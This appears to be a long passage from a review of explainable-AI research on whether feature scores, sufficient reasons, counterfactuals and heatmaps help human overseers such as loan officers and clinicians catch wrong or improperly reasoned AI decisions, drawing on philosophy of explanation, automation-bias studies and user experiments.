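Many tools give each feature a score instead of listing reasons. The best known, SHAP, approximates Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let φ(S) be the system's average output over all possible cases that match the applicant on the features in the set S. With m features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

Sv(i) = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)]

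where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In other words, imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time. The Shapley value of the postcode is the amount by which revealing it changes the average output, averaged over all the orders in which one could reveal the features.

These changes can cancel out, as in this example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), with loan labels added. A system adjusts credit ratings by +1 for everyone in a favoured postcode. Elsewhere, it adds 1.5 for a good record and subtracts 0.5 for a bad one. An applicant with a favoured postcode and a good record gets +1, and her record makes no difference. The average adjustment is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when only her postcode is known, 1.25 when only her record is known, and 1 when both are known. Revealing the postcode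 first raises the average by 0.25, and revealing it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. The record's value is 0.25. An officer who relied on these scores would conclude that her record mattered and her postcode did not, when the opposite is true.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found such failures in simple yes-or-no classifiers. An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score, a relevant feature can score zero, both can happen in the same decision, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. One of their classifiers has the same logic as the citizenship rule above. For the citizen with a good record and a high income, citizenship scores 0, although it is relevant. For a citizen with a bad record and a high income, income scores 1/8, although the system would refuse this person at any income.

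That 1/8 does carry some information, because high incomes help non-citizens and the averages include them. An exact nonzero score always means that the system uses the feature for somebody. A zero is more dangerous because an overseer will naturally read it as "not used".

The SHAP tool adds errors of its own because it estimates Shapley values from samples. In Huang and Marques-Silva's tests, it ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of 3,200 decisions. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that SHAP marked some inputs as relevant even though their connections to the network's hidden layer had a weight of zero.

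Létoffé and colleagues propose correcting the scores by replacing the average output φ(S) with a function that equals 1 if the facts in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise, so that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the applicant approved under the original loan rule, the corrected scores are 2/3 for the postcode and 1/6 each for the record and the income, so the postcode cannot be left out as it can be from a single sufficient reason. The corrected ranking often differs greatly from SHAP's. On an overlap measure from 0 to 1, the average agreement between the two was 0.84 for a decision tree trained on the small "iris" dataset and 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. These tests involved no users, so they don't show whether the corrected scores help anyone catch a bad decision.

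### Philosophical accounts of relevance

Sufficient reasons resemble the philosopher Carl Hempel's older account of explanation, in which explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances. Wesley Salmon replied in the 1970s with cases in which the derivation is sound but explains nothing. In one, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. That outcome follows from the law that no man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills are not the reason for it.

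Requiring explanations to be minimal solves this case, because being a man is enough and the explanation can leave out the pills, but it does not solve the case of the program that stops once it has read the postcode. The approval can be soundly derived from {record, income}, and both facts are needed for that derivation, yet neither contributed to the program's decision.

Salmon proposed that a factor is relevant only if it changes the probability of the outcome within a group of cases. An overseer with access to past decisions can apply this by comparing approval rates inside and outside the favoured postcode, but the result depends on the group chosen. Among applicants with good records and high incomes, the original rule approves everyone, so the postcode looks irrelevant. Among those with bad records, it approves everyone inside the favoured postcode and nobody outside. Salmon later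 decided that statistical relevance was not enough without knowledge of causes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) applies a similar argument to importance scores, calling it an illusion that they can reveal, without causal knowledge, whether a model relies on something it should not.

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treated explanations as answers to why-questions. A why-question has a topic, a contrast class of alternatives to it, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. For example, if the question "why did the system approve the late payer?" is about which facts in the file led to approval, "he has always paid in the end" may be a true and complete answer. But the fault lies in the developers' decision to score past loans by profit, which is an answer only if the question is about what the developers trained the system to achieve. Salmon and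 Philip Kitcher objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, so almost anything could count as explaining anything. Overseers face a more practical difficulty, because whoever designs the display picks the relation, and even an accurate display will omit faults that the relation excludes.

According to Peter Lipton's 1990 difference condition, an explanation of why something happened in one case and not in another must cite a cause that was present in the first case and has no counterpart in the second. His example is paresis, a late complication that only a minority of people with syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, but it can't explain why Jones has paresis and another syphilis patient does not, because they share that cause.

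An explanation of why two cases were decided differently can leave out the causes they share, even when one of those causes is improper. Suppose a system approves only applicants who have both a good record and a favoured postcode, and an officer asks why it approved one applicant and refused another. If the refused applicant has a bad record but lives in the same postcode, a true explanation can cite the record alone. The explanation would have to mention the postcode if the officer chose a refused applicant who has an equally good record but lives elsewhere. The most revealing comparison is with someone who matches the applicant on everything that ought to count but received a different decision. Nancy and Heather are such a pair in Darwiche and Hirth's college example. Both have good grades and did not pass the exam, but the college admits only Heather, who comes from a rich hometown.

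Tim Miller drew on this literature in the 2019 review mentioned earlier. He argued that people have an alternative in mind and expect a few selected causes instead of a complete list, so AI systems should explain themselves in the same way. This is mainly an argument about what people find natural. The selection is also a risk for detection, because a tool that picks the alternative and the causes for the overseer can leave out the postcode at either step.

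### What an explanation adds

A true and relevant explanation is still of no use to an officer who has already taken its content into account. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure explanations by how much they could improve decisions beyond what people achieve without them. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows how the available information relates to the truth. The expected payoff of this ideal agent, given information V, is

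R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

where a is an action, s is the unknown truth and u is the payoff. Let D stand for the decisions a person makes without the explanation, and Z for the explanation. The information the explanation adds is then worth R(D, Z) − R(D). The person's own decisions represent whatever information he or she already uses.

By this standard, two equally true explanations can differ in value. If the officer already approves anyone with a good record and a high income, the explanation {record, income} adds nothing, but {postcode} might add something.

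Guo and colleagues also prove that no explanation can help an ideal agent who already has the whole file, since the tool computes the explanation from the file and the decision. Explanations help real people because people do not extract everything from the file. But the proof assumes that the system is fixed and known. Two systems can make the same decision on the same file for different reasons. If the overseer does not know which one the bank has installed, an explanation can provide information that the file does not contain.

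Guo and colleagues used their measures to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available from the text. Examples of similar reviews, and heatmaps highlighting the words that influenced the AI, each contained roughly a quarter to two-fifths of what people were missing. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points with the examples and 10 with the heatmaps. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that this disappointing result could have been predicted from a pilot study without explanations.

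The hotel experiment also tested heatmaps that highlighted random words, and accuracy still rose by 7 points. Much of the benefit of the real heatmaps may therefore have come from something other than the information in them. The experiment measured overall accuracy, which can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Guo and colleagues also tried a task closer to misalignment: judging whether a model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations listed the model's internal features that were most active on a given text. The reader was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. Three features held nearly all the useful information, but they raised the reader's accuracy by only 2 points, and five features raised it by 4. An explanation can therefore contain evidence of a fault that the reader fails to use, though this is weak evidence about human overseers.

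### Reading too much into an explanation

The officer who sees {record, income} may conclude that the system's rule does not use the postcode. The explanation does not state this, but experiments suggest that people often draw such conclusions. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a medical risk prediction. All were faithful, because the underlying models were simple enough to explain exactly. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open. The right answer for the second was "cannot infer from the explanation".

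People most easily understood plots of how the prediction changed with two features and charts of feature importance. The share who correctly judged the statement that the explanation settled was 85% with the plots, 68% with the charts, 53% with counterfactual explanations and 50% with a display of the whole model. On the statements that the explanation left open, people did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not tell. With importance charts and displays of the whole model, people who over-interpreted the explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that they have read an explanation correctly.

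A typical misreading of counterfactuals is to assume that they identify the most important features. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest change that would raise the score were the most important in the original decision. The loan example shows that this assumption can be wrong. Under "record and postcode", a bad record alone would have reversed the approval, but the record was no more important than the postcode.

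Seeing several explanations together did not reliably correct the interviewees. They tended to settle on one they found intuitive, treat the others as confirmation if those seemed to agree with it, and ignore any that did not. An officer shown a sufficient reason next to a necessary one could do the same, so showing both may not solve the problem of omission.

The researchers then tested a remedy on 316 people. Some saw only an explanation with a brief note on what it communicated. Others could also question a chatbot that told them when the explanation could not answer their question, and why. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised as unanswerable.

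| Explanation | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Chatbot also supplies a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each feature | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves showing the effect of changing one feature | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The people who had used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that were answerable from the explanation, so they had not simply learned to reply "cannot tell" more often. The test measured how well they understood explanations, not whether they could catch wrong decisions. Still, the remedy would be easy to adapt for the loan officer. Next to {record, income}, the display could include a note that other combinations of facts also guarantee approval, with an option to see one that includes the postcode.

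## Why do people accept wrong AI decisions even when they are explained?

An explanation that names the postcode helps only if the officer acts on it. People often follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for themselves, a tendency called automation bias. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits long before explanations of AI decisions became common.

### Automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A loan officer who reads only the files that the system marks as doubtful will make omission errors. One who follows the system's recommendation to approve a loan despite contrary evidence in the file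 makes a commission error.

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction another six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

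When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 against 83.7), even though they were worse at catching the cases where it failed.

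Divided attention is a more likely cause of these errors than excessive faith in the aid. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. The joystick task competed for the students' attention, and a long queue of applications may compete for a loan officer's.

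Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. This may be because training can teach people to question an instruction, but in an omission error there is no instruction to question. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

Professional experience does not remove the problem either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although those who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not appeared. Experts know what evidence normally accompanies a warning, which may lead them to assume it was there.

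Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The students in Skitka's study knew their automated aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Awareness of one's own bias may help more, since training about it reduced commission errors, the kind an overseer makes by accepting a bad decision shown with its explanation.

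### Explanations as a sign of competence

One possible reason explanations fail is that people take the presence of any explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, the form of the explanation should matter little, except that longer and more fluent ones may impress people more. Explanations should also make people more likely to accept both right and wrong decisions, without making them better at telling the two apart. In signal detection terms, this is a change in criterion rather than sensitivity.

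Experiments with empty explanations give this account some support. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites the experiment as evidence that explanations can raise trust whatever their quality. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, described above, heatmaps of random words were also close to empty, yet they raised accuracy almost as much as the real ones. Fok and Weld point out that the AI in that study was much more accurate than the participants, so people could have improved just by deferring to it more often.

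*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written by a language model. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers generated the explanations in 2024 by asking GPT-4o why a given answer was correct, so the explanations were arguments for the answer, not descriptions of how a model had reached it.

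The last two columns of this table apply the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to the pooled results.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

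The negative d′ values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation made people more willing to agree with answers, whether right or wrong, as the competence account predicts, and changed sensitivity less. Adding sources raised sensitivity by about half a standard deviation and hardly changed the criterion.

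People could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them less curious about wrong answers. Without an explanation or sources, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28% did with an explanation.

However, these explanations contained arguments, and a well-argued case for a wrong answer can mislead even a careful reader. The results could therefore mean that people were persuaded by what the explanations said, or simply by being given one. Some evidence suggests that people did read them. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the model's output rather than planting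 them, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

The 69.7% is also striking in itself, because readers could have caught the error in one of the three explanations with simple division. That explanation supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

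### The cost of checking

A second account is that people skip such checks because the effort seems greater than the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a strategic choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort and benefit of engaging with the task against those of accepting the AI's answer.

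A simplified version of this calculation is that a check is worthwhile for the officer if

p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal this, L is what a missed error would cost the officer, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose a missed error means an hour of extra work and a check reveals half of all errors. If one decision in five is wrong, a check is worth up to six minutes. If one in a thousand is wrong, it is worth less than two seconds. An officer who signs without reading may therefore be acting reasonably from a personal point of view, even if the bank or the applicants bear a much larger loss.

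An explanation can change this calculation by lowering k or raising q. The best form should therefore be the one that makes errors quickest to find, and it should help most on tasks that are laborious without it. Necessary reasons have an advantage if they are shorter, as they were in Ignatiev and colleagues' tests on neural networks.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. One form of explanation highlighted the AI's path on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

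The first study compared 170 people who saw highlighted paths with 170 who saw only the AI's answer. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Finding the exit in a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is quick.

The second study gave another 170 people the same paths in words, such as "left, left, up, right". The written paths contained the same information as the highlighting, but people accepted more wrong answers with them in both medium and large mazes. Compared with no explanation, the written paths made no difference at any maze size. This counts against the competence account, which predicts that any explanation should raise acceptance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by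 calling the AI's answers "suggestions". Participants also practised with the AI beforehand and saw it make mistakes. People without that experience may be more impressed by an explanation.

In a study of 114 people, overreliance was also lower when participants earned a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. In another study, of 76 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much of a 100-credit reward participants would give up for an explanation. Participants gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written explanations.

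In the most dramatic result, none of the 15 people who saw a display that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, and the display is unrealistic in that a system that could recognise its own illegal moves could avoid them. A bank with a list of factors that should not count could still use the idea for misaligned decisions, by marking those factors in red wherever they appear in a reason. Like Darwiche and Hirth's bias test, this marking would not flag the late payer's approval.

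### Whether the answer can be verified

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science. It can take an enormous search to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, but anyone can quickly check a proposed colouring. A highlighted path is this kind of certificate.

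This account overlaps with the previous one, since a certificate makes checking easy. They differ over explanations that are easy to read but don't show whether the answer is right. For example, a system might highlight the words in a film review that led it to classify the review as positive, but the reviewer could still pan the film in the next paragraph. Highlighting a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace does settle where he was born. Both explanations are highlights, so on this account nobody can rank forms of explanation without knowing the task.

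Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations. The comparisons also measured the joint accuracy of people and the AI, not the share of the AI's errors that people caught.

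The account leads to a testable prediction about comparisons. Suppose an AI is asked which of three exits is closest to the start. A path to its chosen exit proves that the exit is reachable but not that it is the closest, so Fok and Weld predict that showing this path will not help. Showing the shortest path to each of the three exits should help. Loan decisions can have the same structure. If the bank can fund only one of three applicants, a list of the winner's merits does not show that the other two deserved the loan less.

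A person also needs some standard to verify an answer against. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and for 97 of the participants it also highlighted the words that had most influenced it. Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each biography by how far people disagreed about it without the AI:

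difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who gave the most common answer. The difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong had difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose and reversed on the hardest biographies. The interaction between highlighting and difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with wrong answers (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), and the comparisons within the easy, medium and hard groups were not significant either. Wrong suggestions misled people even on the easiest biographies, with or without highlighting.

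Explanations helped with hard mazes and easy biographies. The results differ because the two tasks were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes effort, but everyone knows what a valid path looks like. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions, so the reader has no clear standard for judging the AI's reasons. An explanation can reduce the effort of checking a decision, but it can't easily supply that standard. An officer who doesn't know whether the bank approves of earning money from penalty charges has a similar problem with the late payer's file.

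There is at least one counterexample. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes people without medical training who read radiology reports with an AI's help. In some cases where they and the AI were both wrong, they switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The paper suggests that explanations can lead people to reflect on their own judgement, which would help even those who did not know the answer at first.

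The verification account applies less well to misaligned decisions than to mistakes. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, as long as it helps the person check the answer. By this standard, {record, income} is an excellent explanation of the original applicant's approval, because the officer can confirm both facts from the file and they merit a loan under bank policy. The approval is correct, but the officer has learned nothing about the postcode. Fok and Weld treat an AI that is right for the wrong reason as a hazard, because the person may reject a correct answer. But someone looking for misalignment needs to find the wrong reason, and only a faithful explanation can reveal it. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits.

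### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing misaligned decisions. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model.

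*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so the explanation showed an improper factor to anyone who could recognise it.

| AI model | Change in accuracy, no heatmap | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
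|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from a baseline accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This is not good evidence that the heatmaps helped. They may have had a moderate benefit, but the interval rules out one large enough to nearly undo the harm.

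The competence account predicts that heatmaps would make people follow the biased model more, but there was no sign of this in the trial. The other accounts fit the results better. To use the heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the bright area is bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model is using age. That takes effort and an understanding of what heatmaps show. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would remove most of those steps, but the trial did not test one. Even a clinician who spots the bias must then make the diagnosis without usable advice.

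Heatmaps may add little to specialists' accuracy even when nobody has biased the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

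### Making people think first

If people accept bad decisions because they do not engage with the explanation, a designer can try to make them engage. Cognitive forcing adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance. The officer might have to record a decision before seeing the AI's, or wait before the explanation appears. Deciding first also guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as a way to make it harder to simply go along with the AI.

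Fok and Weld describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that designs that force people to think about an AI's predictions made them less likely to accept wrong ones, but also less likely to accept right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Fok and Weld add that these designs take more time and mental effort.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Without explanations, the invented loan officer from earlier caught 10 of 20 wrong decisions and rejected 20 of 80 right ones. If forcing moves the officer's criterion to zero and leaves sensitivity unchanged, the officer catches about 13 wrong decisions but rejects about 29 right ones. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does five, total harm falls only from 70 to about 66, before counting the officer's extra time. If each does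 one unit, total harm rises from 30 to about 37.

Deciding first also works only if the officer, working alone, would have decided differently from the AI. In the case of the misread income, an officer who starts with the payslip will probably refuse the loan and then notice that the AI approved it. But an officer who reads the late payer's file first may well approve him, because he has always paid in the end. The AI's decision then matches the officer's, and nothing prompts the officer to check the reasons behind it. For forcing to help here, the bank would have to ask a different question before showing the explanation, such as which facts ought to decide the case. The officer could then compare those facts with the system's reasons, though the late payer's record might still appear in both.

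## Do people catch more errors from sufficient reasons or from counterfactuals?

A bank could show a loan officer either facts that guaranteed an approval (a sufficient reason) or a change that would have reversed it (a counterfactual). Each form can omit an improper factor under some rules, so logic alone favours neither, but people may still make better use of one. Most experiments on the two forms measured how well people predict an AI's output or how much they like its explanations. One experiment compared both forms on loan decisions that were sometimes wrong, and its results lean towards counterfactuals.

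### How Anchors finds a rule

Exact sufficient reasons are hard to compute for large models, so that experiment used rules from the program Anchors. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes these rules as "sufficient" conditions for a prediction. An example is "if the record is good and the income is high, the system approves". The program scores each rule on precision and coverage. Precision is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same decision, which is the probability of sufficiency defined earlier. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the rule.

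According to the documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes Anchors, the program selects the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a minimum precision, such as 95%. Since it cannot try every possible rule, it adds conditions one at a time, estimates the precision of each candidate by running the model on sampled cases, and continues with the most promising ones.

The preference for coverage can hide a fault. The table shows this for the original loan rule in the two towns from the earlier example, where the favoured postcode covers 20% of applicants in one town and 80% in the other.

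| Rule | Precision, 20% town | Coverage, 20% town | Precision, 80% town | Coverage, 80% town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good record | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Good record and high income | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Favoured postcode | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

For the applicant with all three advantages, the best rule at a 95% threshold is "good record and high income" in the first town and "favoured postcode" in the second. The system treats her identically in both towns, but an officer in the first would not see the postcode in the rule because fewer people there benefit from it.

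Large coverage makes sense if the aim is to help people predict many other decisions, which is what Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested in a 2018 user study. Their earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), defines a person's coverage as how often the person feels able to predict the model, and precision as how accurate those predictions are. In the 2018 study, people with Anchors rules predicted the model's behaviour on new cases with higher precision and less effort than people with linear explanations, which give each feature a weight, or with no explanation.

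An if-then rule states when it applies, so people may find it easier to recognise cases it does not cover. That would help an officer who tends to read too much into explanations. But the study did not measure whether people noticed wrong decisions, and explanations that help people predict a model can make them worse at detecting its mistakes. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues) describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which explanations of feature importance had both effects.

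### Rules and counterfactuals for the same loans

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications each. Most had little experience with such decisions. They first practised on eight other applications and learned the right answer after each. In the main session, the AI was right on five applications and wrong on three, although the display gave its accuracy as 83%.

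One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, confidence and stated accuracy, and four more groups saw all of this plus an explanation. Of these four, one saw an Anchors rule in a table, with a row for each condition and the rule's precision and coverage. Another saw counterfactuals, which were three altered versions of the application with the changed values highlighted. The third saw similar past applications, and the fourth saw a chart of SHAP scores.

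The task was hard. Participants who had the AI's advice rejected about 23% of its wrong recommendations and 30% of its right ones (d′ ≈ −0.2). In the main analysis, no explanation improved accuracy at the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest, at p = 0.015.

A follow-up analysis separated right recommendations from wrong ones. Cau and Spano conclude from it that counterfactuals encourage people to follow correct advice. Their coefficients suggest something more interesting for oversight. The estimated effect of counterfactuals on the log-odds of a correct decision was

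0.87 − 0.84 × r

where r is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. When the AI was right, the effect was therefore almost zero (0.03). When it was wrong, the odds of a correct decision were about 2.4 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have caught 20% of the wrong recommendations would catch about 37%. The separate analysis of agreement with the AI fits this reading. On these figures, the effect on agreement should be 0.90 higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones, and the reported difference was 0.98.

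If so, counterfactuals raised sensitivity instead of making people more suspicious of everything. The evidence is still thin, because Cau and Spano had not planned this analysis and it rests on three wrong recommendations seen by about 48 people in each group. The 0.87 met their standard for significance (p = 0.0015), but the 0.84 did not (p = 0.013). It is also unclear which group served as the comparison. They report no similar benefit from rules, but they did not test counterfactuals directly against rules, so the apparent difference between the two may be due to chance.

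The layout probably does not explain the benefit, because the similar past applications had almost the same layout and no measurable effect. Counterfactuals may help because they show the officer a nearly identical applicant who received the opposite decision, so the officer can ask whether the difference between the two should matter. A rule encourages the officer to check that the applicant meets its conditions, which the applicant always does. Participants did not seem to appreciate the help, since they rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP charts.

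### Feature scores against rules

A second paper by Cau and Spano, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), reanalyses part of this experiment together with one on screening job applicants, covering 242 people in all. It compares "local" explanations, which score each feature's contribution to one decision, with "model-centric" ones, which summarise how the model works in general. The "model-centric" label suits the job study. In the loan study, however, the "model-centric" explanations were the Anchors rules, which explain individual decisions, so for half of the data, the comparison is between feature scores and approximate sufficient reasons.

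When the AI was right, the odds that people correctly accepted its recommendation were 1.46 times as high with feature scores (p = 0.03). This result doesn't show whether feature scores help people detect errors.

To measure detection, Cau and Spano analyzed only the 133 decisions in which the AI made a wrong recommendation with low confidence. The effect of the explanation type depended on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People low on this measure copied the AI's errors less often with feature scores than with rules or summaries, and the opposite was true for people high on it (p = 0.041 for the interaction).

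The size of these effects is uncertain. The paper's text reports a fall from about 28% to 11% for the first group and a rise from 17% to 24% for the second, but the regression coefficients imply a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. The higher figures are more plausible, because 72% of participants in the original loan experiment accepted the wrong recommendation made with low confidence. The analysis also leaves out wrong recommendations made with high confidence, which are harder to catch. In the loan experiment, 85% of participants accepted one.

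### Knowing the reason and following the advice anyway

A person may learn what drove a decision and still accept it when it is wrong. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared contrastive rules with contrastive examples, using a simulated app that helped people with diabetes choose insulin doses. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) summarises the findings. Rules helped people identify the feature that had decided the app's advice, and people who saw them felt they understood the app better. But neither rules nor examples helped people predict what the app would advise, and people tended to follow its advice even when it was incorrect.

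People without medical training may have had no way to judge whether a given feature should determine an insulin dose, whereas a loan officer with a written lending policy could check a feature against it. The rules in this experiment were also contrastive, so its results cannot separate the effect of a sufficient reason from that of a comparison.

### "If" and "because"

Warren and colleagues tested 127 people with a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five facts: sex, weight, units of alcohol, duration of drinking, and whether the stomach was full. In the first part, participants judged 40 people and saw the app's answer after each judgment. The answer came with a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", with a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit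 with 3 units, or, in the control version, with no explanation. In the second part, participants judged 40 more people without feedback.

| Sentence after the decision | Correct judgements | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
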